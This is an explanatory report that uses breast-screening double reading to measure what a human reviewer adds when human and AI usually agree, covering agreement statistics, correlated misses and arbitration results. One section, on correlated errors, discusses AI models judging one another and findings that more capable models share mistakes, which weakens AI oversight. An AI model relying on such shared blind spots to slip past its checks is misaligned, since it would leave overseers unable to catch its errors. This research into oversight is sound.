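# Measuring what a human reviewer adds when the human and the AI usually agree

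## How mammograms are read twice, and what "marginal value" means

In human review of artificial intelligence (AI) decisions, a person approves or overrules what an AI system has decided. If the reviewer approves nearly everything, it is hard to tell whether the review is worth its cost. Breast cancer screening is a close parallel with a much longer record. In many countries, two trained people judge every mammogram, an X-ray image of the breast, and they agree on more than nine in ten. Researchers have spent decades estimating what the second person contributes, and more recently have added AI systems to the process.

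### One mammogram in an English centre

The National Health Service (NHS) in England invites women for screening every three years from the age of 50 until they turn 71. In 2024/25 it screened 2.15 million women and found 19,291 cancers, or 9.0 for every 1,000 women, according to NHS England's *Women attending first NHS mammogram hits 10-year high* (2026).

A mammographer takes two images of each breast, usually one from above and one from the side. A first reader examines the images and decides whether to recall the woman, which means calling her back for further tests. (In this report, "recall" never refers to the machine-learning measure.) A second reader then examines the same images and also decides whether to recall her. Either reader may be a radiologist, a breast clinician or a radiographer with advanced training, as Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) explain in *Impact of using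 artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*. This process is called double reading, and the official English specification, *Breast screening pathway requirements*, makes it compulsory for every screening examination.

If both readers pass the images, the woman should get a letter within two weeks, and her next invitation comes three years later. If one reader wants to recall her and the other does not, the case is discordant and goes to arbitration, where a further human decision settles it. Public Health England's *Guidance on who can undertake arbitration* (2016), since withdrawn, described two common forms of arbitration, by a third reader with the final say or by a small panel. It also states that an arbitrator cannot increase the sensitivity of the reading and can only reduce unnecessary recalls. Arbitrators see only cases that a reader has already flagged, so a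 cancer that both readers missed never reaches them.

A recalled woman should be offered a clinic appointment within three weeks of her mammogram. Staff there examine her and take more images, usually mammograms and ultrasound. If they still suspect cancer, they take a tissue sample with a needle (a biopsy), as *Clinical guidance for breast cancer screening assessment* sets out. Most recalled women do not have cancer and go back to being screened every three years.

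Centres depart from this outline in two ways. When both readers want to recall a woman, some centres send her straight to the clinic, while others put every proposed recall through arbitration. Some centres also let the second reader see the first reader's decision, while others don't. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) describes the practice of five NHS services in 2015–2016. Three arbitrated only disagreements, and two arbitrated all proposed recalls. Only one of the five blinded its second readers. The arbitration rule changes the workload a good deal. Arbitrators saw between 2.7% and 3.9% of women at the services that arbitrated only disagreements, and 5.6% and 12.1% at the other two.

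Reading procedures differ in other countries. In Germany, two radiologists read each mammogram independently, and if either finds it suspicious, they meet with a head radiologist in a consensus conference, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. In the United States, one reader normally decides alone. Because double reading takes different forms, an estimate of what the second reader adds applies only to the process in which it was measured.

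### The basic measures, on 1,000 invented women

The women in this table are invented, but the proportions are close to English ones.

| | Cancer found at screening or before the next screen | No cancer found | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled | 9 | 31 | 40 |
| Not recalled | 3 | 957 | 960 |
| Total | 12 | 988 | 1,000 |

Six measures come out of it:

- The recall rate is the share of screened women whom the centre calls back: 40 of 1,000, or 4%.
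- The cancer detection rate is the number of cancers found at screening per 1,000 women, here 9.
- The positive predictive value is the share of recalled women who turn out to have cancer: 9 of 40, or 22.5%.
- An interval cancer is one diagnosed after a negative screen and before the next scheduled one. There are 3 per 1,000.
- Sensitivity is the share of women with cancer whom the centre recalled: 9 of 12, or 75%.
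- Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom it did not recall: 957 of 988, or 96.9%.

The clinic can fill in the top row within weeks, because every recalled woman gets further tests. The row below it takes three years, because the 960 women with clear mammograms don't get biopsies. The only way to check their results is to wait and see who develops cancer.

Waiting is an imperfect check because in about 80% of interval cancers, no cancer is visible on the earlier mammogram, according to the English guidance on interval cancers, *Breast screening*. Many will have grown since. The national limits in *NHS Breast screening programme screening standards* reflect this, allowing fewer than 0.65 invasive interval cancers per 1,000 women in the first year after a screen but up to 1.65 in the third. The numbers are also so small that a single centre needs at least three years of data to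 calculate a meaningful rate.

Sensitivity depends heavily on how long researchers follow women and which cancers they count, so sensitivities from studies with different follow-up are not comparable. Warren and colleagues followed women for 39 months, long enough to include the next round of screening, and counted the cancers found in that round as ones the first screen might have caught. By that definition, two human readers with arbitration had a sensitivity of 48%. In the invented table, if the next round finds cancer in 7 of the 957 women, which is about the rate in Kelly and colleagues' data, sensitivity falls from 9 in 12 to 9 in 19, or 47%, even though the readers' decisions are the same.

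Screening aims to prevent deaths, and none of these measures shows directly how many it prevents. The NHS programme uses cancer detection as a proxy because mortality data arrive too late to guide it, as *Guidance for radiology and advanced radiographic practice* acknowledges. But some cancers found at screening would never have caused harm, and the NHS patient leaflet, *Your guide to NHS breast screening*, lists finding them as the main risk of taking part. A reader who finds more cancers has probably done some good, but the count alone doesn't show how much.

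### Marginal value

The marginal value of a reviewer is the difference in outcomes between a process with that reviewer and the same process without them. The idea has a precedent in the evaluation of medical tests. *Comparative accuracy* (Bossuyt, Irwig and colleagues, 2006) objected that most studies compared a new test only with each patient's true condition. It proposed also comparing the new test with the tests already in use, and asking whether it would replace an existing test, be used beforehand to decide which patients get that test, or be added to it.

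A second reader's marginal value depends on how much their findings overlap with the first reader's, and above all on what they catch among the first reader's misses. Their own accuracy is therefore a poor guide to it. Suppose each reader flagged 8 of the 9 cancers found at screening in the table, with 7 in common. The second reader would add one cancer. If both had flagged the same 8, the second reader would have been just as accurate but would have added nothing.

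Marginal value also has more than one component. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* reports that, in a southern region of the Netherlands, a second reader raised detection from 6.2 to 7.0 cancers per 1,000 screens and recall from 3.0% to 3.6%. That is 0.8 more cancers and 6 more recalls per 1,000 screens, and it required a second reading of every mammogram. Whether the added detection justifies the added recalls and reading is a separate judgement.

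The definition must state exactly what "without" means. Removing the second reader also removes arbitration, because the first reader then has no one to disagree with. The Dutch type of comparison therefore measures the combined effect of the second reader and everything that follows from having one. In a centre with arbitration, that can include preventing a recall, when the second reader doubts the first reader's suspicion and the arbitrator agrees with the second reader.

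Once an AI enters the process there are three comparisons, which are easy to run together:

| Question | Process with the addition | Process without it |
|---|---|---|
| What does a second human add to a first? | Two people read | One person reads |
| What does an AI add to a human? | A person and an AI read | One person reads |
| What does a human add to an AI? | A person and an AI read | The AI reads alone |

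The last two rows start from the same process and differ only in what is removed, but their results can differ widely. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a person alone finds 8 cancers, an AI alone finds 9, and the two together, with human arbitration, find those same 9. Adding the AI to the person then finds one more cancer, while adding the person to the AI finds no more. The person may still be worth including if they reduce recalls. If the AI alone would recall 65 women and the combined process recalls 40, human judgement spares 25 women a visit to the clinic. Human judgement can also do harm, because people sometimes overrule an AI that was right, as happened at arbitration in Warren and colleagues' study.

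### Where AI can enter the process

*Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) reviews 13 studies and sorts the uses of AI into three groups. In the most common, one person still reads every mammogram, the AI acts as the second reader, and people arbitrate when the two disagree. A simpler version skips arbitration and recalls any woman whom either the person or the AI flags.

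AI can also do triage, scoring each mammogram first to determine how many people read it. In the least automated version, one or two people read every mammogram. Other versions clear the lowest-scoring mammograms without a human reading, and some also automatically recall the women whose mammograms score highest.

In the remaining family the AI puts marks on the image while a person reads it. It has no vote, and the person decides.

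AI can also serve as an extra reader after the humans. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) tested this in Aberdeen. Two people read and arbitrated as usual while an AI processed the same images in the background, with its output hidden from them. The AI's result went to human reviewers for another look only when it flagged a woman the readers had decided not to recall. A variant in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* sends the AI's highest-risk cases to the readers' ordinary consensus meeting.

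These arrangements measure different things. The Aberdeen design isolates what an AI adds to two human readers, since any cancer found in the extra review is one that routine reading had missed. A study that replaces the second reader with an AI compares two human readers with one human and an AI. It can show whether the AI does as well as a second human reader, but not what the remaining human contributes, because that person is present on both sides of the comparison.

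To learn what a human adds to an AI, researchers need to estimate how the AI would do alone, but screening programmes have had little reason to consider using AI that way. Four of the studies that Sossavi and colleagues reviewed included an AI working alone, but the reviewers left those results out of their pooled analysis because the arrangement had no direct counterpart in clinical practice. According to the University of Warwick, the British EDITH trial will compare experts working with AI against experts working without it in a planned 660,000 women, and a human expert will read every image. Screening studies therefore seldom measure directly what a human adds to an AI, which is the question closest to human oversight of AI, although some of them hold relevant data.

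### Why high agreement is ambiguous

The same question arises wherever a person must approve an AI's decisions. Suppose the reviewer approves 98 of every 100. The AI may be good and leave few errors to catch. The reviewer may instead be deferring to the AI, and approving errors they could have caught if they hadn't seen its answer first. Or the AI and the reviewer may miss the same errors.

The approval rate looks the same in all three situations, and the reviewer adds little in any of them, but each needs a different remedy. If the AI is good, the organisation might reasonably review fewer cases. If the reviewer defers to the AI, they might do better by judging each case before seeing its answer. If both miss the same things, neither change would help, and the organisation needs a different kind of check.

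Human readers share blind spots too. At the two London centres that Warren and colleagues studied, at least one of the two original readers had flagged about 15% of the women who went on to have interval cancers. Both readers had cleared the other 85%. Most of those cancers were probably not visible at the time. But according to the English guidance, *Breast screening*, about 7% of interval cancers are ones that most readers would have detected on the earlier mammogram. At 3 interval cancers per 1,000 women, and with 2.15 million women screened in a year, that is roughly 450 women. Each of their screens was recorded as a case on which the readers agreed, unless one reader raised a doubt and arbitration dismissed it.

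## What an agreement rate can and cannot show

An agreement rate carries some information about a reviewer's marginal value, and simple arithmetic shows how much. Take decisions with two possible answers, such as recall or no recall, and a reviewer who changes a share d of them. With only two answers, each change either corrects an error or introduces one. Let q be the share of changes that are right. Corrections add dq to accuracy and new errors subtract d(1 − q), so the net change is

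d(2q − 1).

A reviewer who approves 98 of every 100 decisions changes the other 2, so d is 0.02. If nine in ten of their changes are right, accuracy rises by 1.6 percentage points. If half are right, accuracy stays the same, and if only three in ten are right, it falls by 0.8 points. The approval rate caps the gain at 2 points but doesn't show whether accuracy rises or falls, or by how much. The cap still holds when there are more than two possible answers, but some changes will then replace one wrong answer with another and leave accuracy unchanged.

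Accuracy treats all errors as equally bad, and it leaves out the price of the review. Give each good change a benefit B, each bad change a harm H and each reviewed case a cost c, all in the same unit. The value of the review per case is then

d[qB − (1 − q)H] − c.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a good change is worth £200, a bad one does £100 of damage and each review costs £2. A reviewer who changes 2% of decisions, and is right in 80% of those changes, adds a net 80 pence per case. If only 60% of the changes are right, accuracy still rises by 0.4 percentage points, but the review loses 40 pence per case.

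A high agreement rate can sometimes show that a review isn't worth its cost. Even a reviewer who is never wrong is worth at most dB − c, so at these prices one who changes fewer than 1 decision in 100 cannot cover their cost. But frequent changes don't show that a review is worthwhile, because most of them may be bad.

Medical researchers have long weighed tests in much this way. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning* traces the idea to a formula of Peirce's that adds a profit for each true positive and subtracts a loss for each false one. The modern version is "net benefit", which Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, explain as true positives minus false positives, with the false positives multiplied by an exchange rate. The rate comes from the lowest risk at which a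 doctor would act. A doctor who would do up to ten biopsies to find one high-grade prostate cancer acts at a risk of 10%, and so treats a missed cancer as nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. The formula above has the same threshold if we ignore c, since a reviewer's changes do more good than harm when q exceeds H/(B + H). Vickers and colleagues also describe subtracting a "test harm" for the burden of the test itself, which corresponds to c. All these weights are judgements about outcomes, and nobody can work them out from a record of agreement.

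### Agreement between English readers

The best data on how often screening readers agree come from *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers* (Quinn, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2026). The study included 401,682 women from 22 centres in CO-OPS, an English trial that collected screening data between December 2012 and November 2014. Two of 192 readers judged each woman's mammogram, and the second reported not seeing the first's decision. This restriction matters because readers can also agree when one defers to the other. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, which used data from the same trial, found that second readers who could see the first decision were more likely to go along with a recall.

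Of the women, 86,287 were attending their first screen and 315,395 had attended before. The results for those who had attended before are below, where "flagged" means that a reader wanted to recall the woman.

| Later screens | Second reader flagged | Second reader did not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reader flagged | 7,488 | 4,820 | 12,308 |
| First reader did not flag | 3,900 | 299,187 | 303,087 |
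| Total | 11,388 | 304,007 | 315,395 |

Percentage agreement is the share of women in the two cells where the readers gave the same answer. Here it is 7,488 plus 299,187 out of 315,395, or 97.2%. A second reader who passed every mammogram without looking at it would agree with the first almost as often, on 303,087 women, or 96.1%.

Statisticians have tried to deal with this by subtracting the agreement that chance alone would produce. The commonest such measure is Cohen's kappa:

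kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is how often the two readers would agree if each kept the same recall rate but picked the women at random. The first reader flagged 3.90% of women and the second 3.61%. Picking at random, they would both flag 0.14% of women and both pass 92.63%, for a chance agreement of 92.77%. Kappa is then (97.24 − 92.77) / (100 − 92.77) = 0.618, or 61.8 on the 100-point scale Quinn and colleagues use.

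At first screens kappa was practically the same, at 61.6, but agreement was only 93.6%, so the readers disagreed more than twice as often. This is plausible, since they have no earlier image to compare with a woman's first mammogram. Kappa doesn't reflect the difference because it equals one minus the ratio of actual disagreement to chance disagreement. Readers flag more women at first screens, which also raises chance disagreement, from 7.2% to 16.7%. Actual disagreement is about 38% of the chance level in both groups.

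Kappa can even reverse a comparison based on percent agreement. At later screens the readers agreed on 90.2% of women with cancer and 97.4% of women without it, but kappa was 80.3 for the women with cancer and 51.0 for the others. This can happen because kappa depends on how the agreements are divided between the categories, as a small example in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* shows. Two examiners gave yes-or-no ratings to 60 eyes and agreed on 53, with 52 rated "yes" and only one rated "no". Kappa was 0.18. Dividing the same 53 agreements into 27 and 26 raised it to 0.77. Researchers often describe kappa values in words using a scale by Landis and Koch, on which 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial". *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that Landis and Koch acknowledged the cut-offs were arbitrary.

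Quinn and colleagues conclude that kappa is unsuitable where recall is rare and recommend percentage agreement, the prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK) or Gwet's agreement coefficient (Gwet's AC) instead. PABAK fixes chance agreement at one half, so it equals twice the percentage agreement minus one and adds no information to the percentage. Gwet's AC keeps the form of kappa but assumes that raters agree by chance only when they guess. Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025) note in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* that when both raters give positive ratings equally often, the chance agreement in Gwet's AC equals the disagreement expected by chance under kappa. For the later screens, Gwet's AC therefore subtracts about 7% for chance, while kappa subtracts 93%.

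| | First screens | Later screens |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | 93.6 | 97.2 |
| Cohen's kappa | 61.6 | 61.8 |
| PABAK | 87.2 | 94.5 |
| Gwet's AC | 92.3 | 97.0 |

The recommendation to use PABAK and Gwet's AC instead of kappa makes sense for comparing consistency between groups with different recall rates. But kappa would be more useful to a supervisor worried about inattentive reviewers. At later screens, a reader who passed everyone without looking would score 92.2 on PABAK, 95.9 on Gwet's AC and zero on kappa.

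All four measures also depend on how readily the readers flag cases. In Quinn and colleagues' data, percentage agreement was highest when both readers had low recall rates and lowest when both had high ones, apparently because readers with high recall rates recall different women. A centre could raise its agreement rate just by pairing two readers who rarely recall women. Geijer and colleagues also warn that agreement estimates have no direct connection to clinical utility, so measuring what the second reader added requires knowing which women had cancer.

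### The same table, split by cancer

Quinn and colleagues provide that split. They count any cancer found at the screen itself, before the next screen, or at the next screen.

| Later screens | With cancer | Without cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Both readers flagged | 2,564 | 4,924 |
| Only the first reader flagged | 211 | 4,609 |
| Only the second reader flagged | 338 | 3,562 |
| Neither reader flagged | 2,464 | 296,723 |
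| Total | 5,577 | 309,818 |

One cell here differs from the published table, which lists 4,492 women without cancer whom both readers flagged. That number is inconsistent with the published agreement of 97.36% and with the table's own row and column totals, which require 4,924. The same cell for first screens is 4,492, so someone probably copied it across by mistake.

The two readers agreed 97.2% of the time. The first reader flagged 2,775 women with cancer, and the second reader alone flagged another 338, or 12% more. The second reader alone also flagged 3,562 women without cancer. If every flag led to a recall, adding the second reader would change 3,900 decisions, or 1.2% of the total, and only 8.7% of those changes would be right. By the formula, accuracy would fall by 1.0 percentage point.

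The fall in accuracy reflects the measure more than the reader. A programme that recalled nobody would be right about 98.2% of these women, against 96.1% for the first reader working alone. When cancer is rare, a programme can score higher on raw accuracy by leaving it undetected. The value formula instead weighs cancers found against unneeded recalls. The second reader's flags would bring 10.5 unneeded recalls for each woman with cancer, so they are worthwhile if finding one cancer outweighs both that many false alarms and the 933 extra readings needed to find it. The first reader's flags bring far fewer unneeded recalls, at 3.4 per cancer.

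What the second reader adds also depends on the rule for disagreements. The table compares three rules with the first reader's decisions alone.

| Rule | Decisions changed | Right changes | Wrong changes | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall if either reader flags | 3,900 | 338 | 3,562 | −1.0 points |
| Recall only if both flag | 4,820 | 4,609 | 211 | +1.4 points |
| Settle every disagreement correctly | 4,947 | 4,947 | 0 | +1.6 points |

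The agreement rate is 97.2% in every row. Requiring two flags improves accuracy but misses 211 more women with cancer, while requiring only one lowers accuracy but finds 338 more. The agreement rate alone would limit any gain in accuracy to 2.8 points, the share of women on whom the readers disagreed. Even perfect arbitration would gain less than that, because the first reader was already right in many of the disagreements.

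Kappa shows little about what the second reader adds. It was practically identical at first and later screens, but the second reader's flags were not equally useful. At first screens, the second reader alone flagged 80 women with cancer and 2,386 without. That is 0.9 women with cancer per 1,000 screened, close to the 1.1 at later screens, but with about 30 unneeded flags for each woman with cancer, nearly three times as many as at later screens.

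The count of 338 may overstate how many cancers were found through the second reader's solo flags, because English centres send disagreements to arbitration, and an arbitrator can dismiss a correct flag. At later screens, at least one reader flagged 3,113 women with cancer, but the programme found only 2,819 cancers at the time. Assuming that every cancer found was in a flagged woman, the other 294 women were given a negative result and diagnosed later. Arbitrators must have dismissed the flags for some of them, and others may have had a normal result at the clinic. In a few, the reader may have flagged a harmless feature while the cancer developed elsewhere. The second reader's solo flags therefore led to the detection of between 44 and 338 cancers at the screen, depending on how many of the 294 women only that reader had flagged.

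The programme also had no next-screen data for 34,340 of the later-screen women, about 11%, and the analysis counts them as free of cancer. If cancer was as common among them as among the women who returned, roughly 260 of them had it.

### Errors that neither reader flags

Neither reader flagged 2,464 of the women with cancer, the largest group after those whom both flagged. These joint misses don't count toward the second reader's marginal value, since the outcome is the same with or without that reader. They matter because a record of agreement makes them look like confirmed negatives, and because a different kind of check might find them.

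It might be possible to estimate their number from the disagreements, without waiting three years. Ecologists face a similar problem when they count the fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them, put them back and see what share of a second catch is marked. If half are, the first catch was probably about half of all the fish. This method is called capture-recapture. Its two-sample version, which *Doubly robust capture-recapture methods for estimating population size* (2021) attributes to Petersen in 1896, assumes that the two samples are independent.

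Here the two readers are the two catches. The second reader flagged 2,564 of the 2,775 women with cancer whom the first reader had flagged, or 92.4%. If the second reader was equally good at finding the cancers the first had missed, the 338 they found would be 92.4% of those cancers, and both readers would have missed about 28 (211 × 338 / 2,564). Follow-up showed that both had missed 2,464, nearly 90 times as many, so the second reader had flagged only 12% of the women whose cancer the first had missed.

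Looking more closely at the flagged cases would not have exposed the error. Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield (2021), in *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation*, describe this as a missing-data problem. Estimating the total requires an assumption that links the cases somebody caught to those nobody caught, and that assumption cannot be tested with the data. Models that fit the observed cases equally well can yield arbitrarily different totals. Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues advise against producing an estimate if no assumption can be justified for the problem at hand.

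Screening researchers have tried less demanding assumptions. Böhning and Patilea (2008), in *A capture-recapture approach for screening using two diagnostic tests*, considered programmes that follow up only people with at least one positive test, and found that the data often contradict independence. Their estimators allow the two tests to be associated but assume that the association is the same in people with and without the disease. A simple version for mammograms would assume that a flag from the first reader multiplies the odds of a flag from the second by the same factor whether or not the woman has cancer. Using the total number of women whom neither reader flagged, this version gives 2,475 joint misses at later screens, close to the true 2,464. At first screens it gives 278, but follow-up found 461. The match at later screens was partly luck, and without follow-up nobody could have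 known which of the two results to trust.

Capture-recapture failed so badly here partly because many of the 2,464 cancers were not visible at the time of the screen. All of them were found afterwards, most at the next round three years later, and a tumour can grow a great deal in that time. A capture-recapture estimate covers only cancers that each reader had some chance of catching, so it leaves out any that left no trace on the image.

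Several teams have re-examined earlier mammograms to see how much was visible. For 1,225 cancers found by screening in Norway, Hovda, Tsuruda and colleagues (2020), in *Radiological review of prior screening mammograms of screen-detected breast cancer*, had panels of five radiologists examine the mammograms from two years before. The panels found nothing at the site of the cancer in 46% of cases, minor or non-specific signs in 32%, and an obvious finding that should have led to a recall in 22%. Jiang, Gandomkar and colleagues (2024), in *AI for interpreting screening mammograms*, classed 25% of the cancers as missed in an Australian collection of 729 whose earlier mammograms two readers had passed as normal.

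Few interval cancers are plain misses. According to Public Health England's *Interval cancers explained*, most readers would have detected only about 7% of them, and a further 13% had left changes too subtle for most readers. In *Tumour growth rate and invasive interval cancer characteristics*, Nanaa, Manavaki and colleagues (2025) reviewed 476 interval cancers from an English screening service. They could not see 41% of the cancers even in hindsight, while 29% had looked benign, 25% showed minimal signs of malignancy and 5% looked suspicious. From the growth rates of the visible tumours, they estimated that the invisible ones had a median size of 1.7 mm at screening. They assumed that tumours become detectable at about 5 mm in fatty tissue and 10 mm in dense tissue.

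Those reviews probably overstate what a reader could have caught. The Norwegian panels had all the later images and pathology reports, and knowing where a cancer turned up makes a faint shadow look suspicious.

Invisible tumours don't seem to explain the whole gap. If the Norwegian 22% applies to the 2,117 later-screen women whose cancer was found at the next round, and the English 7% to the 641 with interval cancers, about 510 cancers were plainly visible. Even after removing all 294 women whom a reader had flagged, more than 200 are left, compared with a prediction of 28. This estimate is crude. Besides the hindsight, the Norwegian images were taken only two years before diagnosis, when tumours would have been larger than at three. Unless these biases are very large, the two readers also tended to miss the same visible cancers. Both were looking at the same image, so breast tissue that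 hid a tumour from one reader was likely to hide it from the other.

### Correlated errors in general

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, state the general relation for any two judges, in a study of AI models that check each other. If the judges miss shares p₁ and p₂ of the errors, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

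p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)].

The first term is the share of errors that two independent judges would both miss by chance. The second is the share added because they find the same cases hard. In the pairs of AI models that the study tested, correlation accounted for about half of the joint errors. Miss rates alone leave a wide range of possible joint miss rates. If one judge misses 10% of errors and the other misses 5%, they would both miss 0.5% if they were independent, but could both miss as much as 5% if the first judge missed every error that the second did.

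At later screens the first reader missed 50.2% of the women who had or would develop cancer, and the second missed 48.0%. If their misses had been independent, they would have jointly missed 1,344 women. They actually jointly missed 2,464, which implies a correlation of 0.80. The first reader caught only 211 of the second reader's 2,675 misses, or 8%. The capture-recapture estimate was even lower than 1,344 because, without follow-up, it also overestimated the share of cancers the readers caught, at 88% and 92% instead of 50% and 52%. Much of the correlation again reflects tumours that were invisible to everyone, so it does not measure shared carelessness.

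Replacing one judge with an AI could lower the correlation if the AI finds different cases hard, but the evidence on pairs of AI models is discouraging. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models' errors overlap substantially, especially for more accurate models and models from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) adjusted for the agreement expected from the models' accuracy alone, and also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

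Gorbett and colleagues had pairs of 15 models judge the same true and false statements. With acceptance rates held equal across methods, both models in a pair accepted 13.3% of the false statements when they answered in writing, and in the worst case 37% of the statements that both accepted were false. Pairing models from different families helped little, and the accuracy of the individual judges mattered more than their diversity. For one kind of classifier trained on the models' internal activity, pairing across families cut the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 but the joint acceptance of false statements only from 9.8% to 8.9%. For another kind, joint acceptance rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

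Their study offers a way to prove that some joint errors exist without knowing the correct answers. Both judges assess a statement and its opposite, such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". A judge who accepts both must be wrong about one. If two judges both do this on the same 6 pairs out of 100, they share at least 6 errors. The method cannot catch judges who accept the false statement and consistently reject the true one, and it needs cases that come in opposites, which mammograms don't.

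The overlap that matters for human review is between human and AI errors, and it is likely but probably partial. Jiang and colleagues adapted two AI models to local images and tested them on their 729 Australian cancers. The models detected 83% and 80% of the cancers that two human readers had earlier missed, and 90% and 87% of the rest. The cancers that the readers had missed were somewhat harder for the AI too, though it still detected most of them. The paper does not make clear whether the models were given the earlier mammogram, on which the readers missed the cancer, or the later one, on which the programme found it. If they were given the later one, the test shows that these cancers remained harder to detect, but not how many an AI would have caught at the time both readers missed them.

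## What second readers added in routine screening

Screening programmes record each reader's decision and the results of any further tests, so researchers can count the cancers that only the second reader flagged. These made up roughly one in ten of the cancers found in large studies in England, Norway and the Netherlands. The number of extra recalls needed to find them varied, mainly because the programmes handled disagreements between readers differently.

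### The records of three programmes

The English figures come from the CO-OPS trial, which also supplied Quinn and colleagues' agreement data. In *Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening* (2018), Sian Taylor-Phillips and colleagues analysed a year of records on 805,206 women from 33 centres. First readers wanted to recall 38,295 women (4.76%). Second readers wanted to recall another 11,562, bringing the total flagged to 6.19%. Arbitrators cleared about a third of the flagged women, and the centres recalled 32,863 (4.08%). They found 7,055 cancers. Only the second reader had flagged the woman in 627 of these cases (8.9%).

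Arbitrators cleared more women than the second readers had added, because they also reviewed women whom only the first reader had flagged and, at some centres, women whom both readers had flagged. The two readings were not always independent, since only 12 of the 33 centres hid the first reader's decision from the second (Yee, *Does double reading improve breast cancer screening?*).

In Norway, each reader scores the mammogram from 1 (normal) to 5 (high suspicion), and a score of 2 or more from either reader sends the case to a consensus meeting. *Screening-detected breast cancers* (2009) covers 1,033,870 screens. The readers disagreed on 5.3% of them, and those screens accounted for 1,326 (23.6%) of the 5,611 cancers found at screening.

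The second reader accounts for only part of the 23.6%, because that figure includes every cancer that either reader missed. Hofvind, Geller and Skaane (2008), in *Arbitration Cancers in a Population-based Breast Cancer Screening Program*, split practically the same cancers by reader. The first reader had marked the mammograms of 549 women with cancer as negative, and the second had done so for 782. The programme would have missed the 549, or 9.8% of all the cancers, if it had dropped the second reader, and the 782 if it had dropped the first.

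*Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* covers 99,013 mammograms from a Dutch region, each read by two radiologists who did not see each other's decisions. The programme had the simplest rule, recalling every woman whom either radiologist flagged. First readers flagged 2,928 women, of whom 616 had cancer. Second readers flagged another 612, of whom 82 had cancer.

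| | England | Norway | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screens | 805,206 | 1,033,870 | 99,013 |
| What happened when readers disagreed | Third reader or group decided | Consensus meeting decided | Automatic recall |
| Cancers found | 7,055 | 5,611 | 698 |
| Flagged only by the second reader | 627 (8.9%) | 549 (9.8%) | 82 (11.7%) |
| The same, per 1,000 screens | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Recalls per 1,000 screens, compared with the first reader's decisions | 6.7 fewer | Unknown | 6.2 more |

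The Norwegian entry for recalls is unknown because the scores don't show whom a reader working alone would have recalled. A score of 2 means "probably benign", and a lone reader would be unlikely to recall everyone they had scored 2. Readers sent 7.4% of screens to consensus, and the programme recalled only 3.5%.

The Dutch region had one more check, which is not in the table. The mammographers who took the images also noted whether they would recall the woman. When a mammographer had doubts but both radiologists passed the images, a supervising radiologist looked again. This led to 22 more recalls and the detection of 6 more cancers. The numbers are small, but both radiologists had missed all 6 cancers, and the check needed fewer than four recalls per cancer found, a better yield than the second reader's.

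### Extra recalls per extra cancer

In the Netherlands, the second reader added 612 recalls and found 82 more cancers. That is 7.5 extra recalls per extra cancer, of which 6.5 were false alarms. The first reader made 4.8 recalls per cancer found.

The Dutch study found no significant difference in positive predictive value between one reader (21.0%) and two (19.7%), but the first reader's recalls make up most of the recalls behind both figures. Among the women whom only the second reader flagged, 13.4% had cancer. A programme deciding whether to keep its second reader needs the 13.4% figure, because the first reader's recalls would happen anyway.

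In England, the second reader's effect on recalls depended on arbitration. If the centres had recalled every woman either reader flagged, the second reader would have added 11,562 recalls and at least 627 cancers, or up to 18 recalls per cancer. With arbitration, the centres still found those 627 cancers while recalling 5,432 fewer women than the first readers wanted to, so there were no extra recalls to count per cancer. False alarms, meaning recalls without a cancer diagnosis, fell 19%, from 31,867 to 25,808.

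The gain of 627 is probably too high, because a first reader working alone would also have found some cancers that arbitrators dismissed. At the later screens that Quinn and colleagues analysed, the second reader's contribution, calculated above, was between 44 and 338 cancers, or 0.14 to 1.1 per 1,000 women. Even at the lower limit, double reading found slightly more cancers than single reading would have.

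Norwegian follow-up gives some idea of how often dismissals miss cancer. In the 2009 study, consensus meetings dismissed 40,312 screens, and 117 interval cancers followed, about 1 for every 345 dismissals. Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues (2022), in *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations*, followed 487,118 women screened between 2006 and 2017. They coincidentally also counted 117 interval cancers, after 30,242 dismissals, and another 277 dismissed women had cancer detected at the next screening round. Compared with women whom both readers had passed, dismissed women had 2.4 times the odds of an interval cancer and 2.8 times the odds of a cancer at the next screen.

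If dismissed women had had the same risk as women whom both readers passed, they would have had about 70 fewer interval cancers and 180 fewer cancers at the next screen. Consensus errors probably don't account for all 250 extra cancers, because women whom the programme recalled and then cleared also had 1.8 times the usual odds of an interval cancer. This suggests that women with suspicious-looking mammograms are at higher risk in general. Still, 250 is a large number compared with the 697 cancers that the programme found by recalling women on whom the readers had disagreed.

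In the current Dutch procedure, one of the two radiologists looks again at a disputed case, and a third decides if necessary (Gommers, 2026, *Improving Screening Mammography Interpretation*). *Finding the optimal recall rate in breast cancer screening* (van der Waal, Abbey and colleagues, 2026) reports newer data, from 2019. Individual readers wanted to recall 2.26% of women and flagged 5.8 cancers per 1,000 readings, while the full process recalled 2.33% and found 6.4 per 1,000. The full process therefore added about 1.3 recalls for each extra cancer, compared with 7.5 when every disagreement led to a recall. This estimate is rough because the full process found only 210 cancers.

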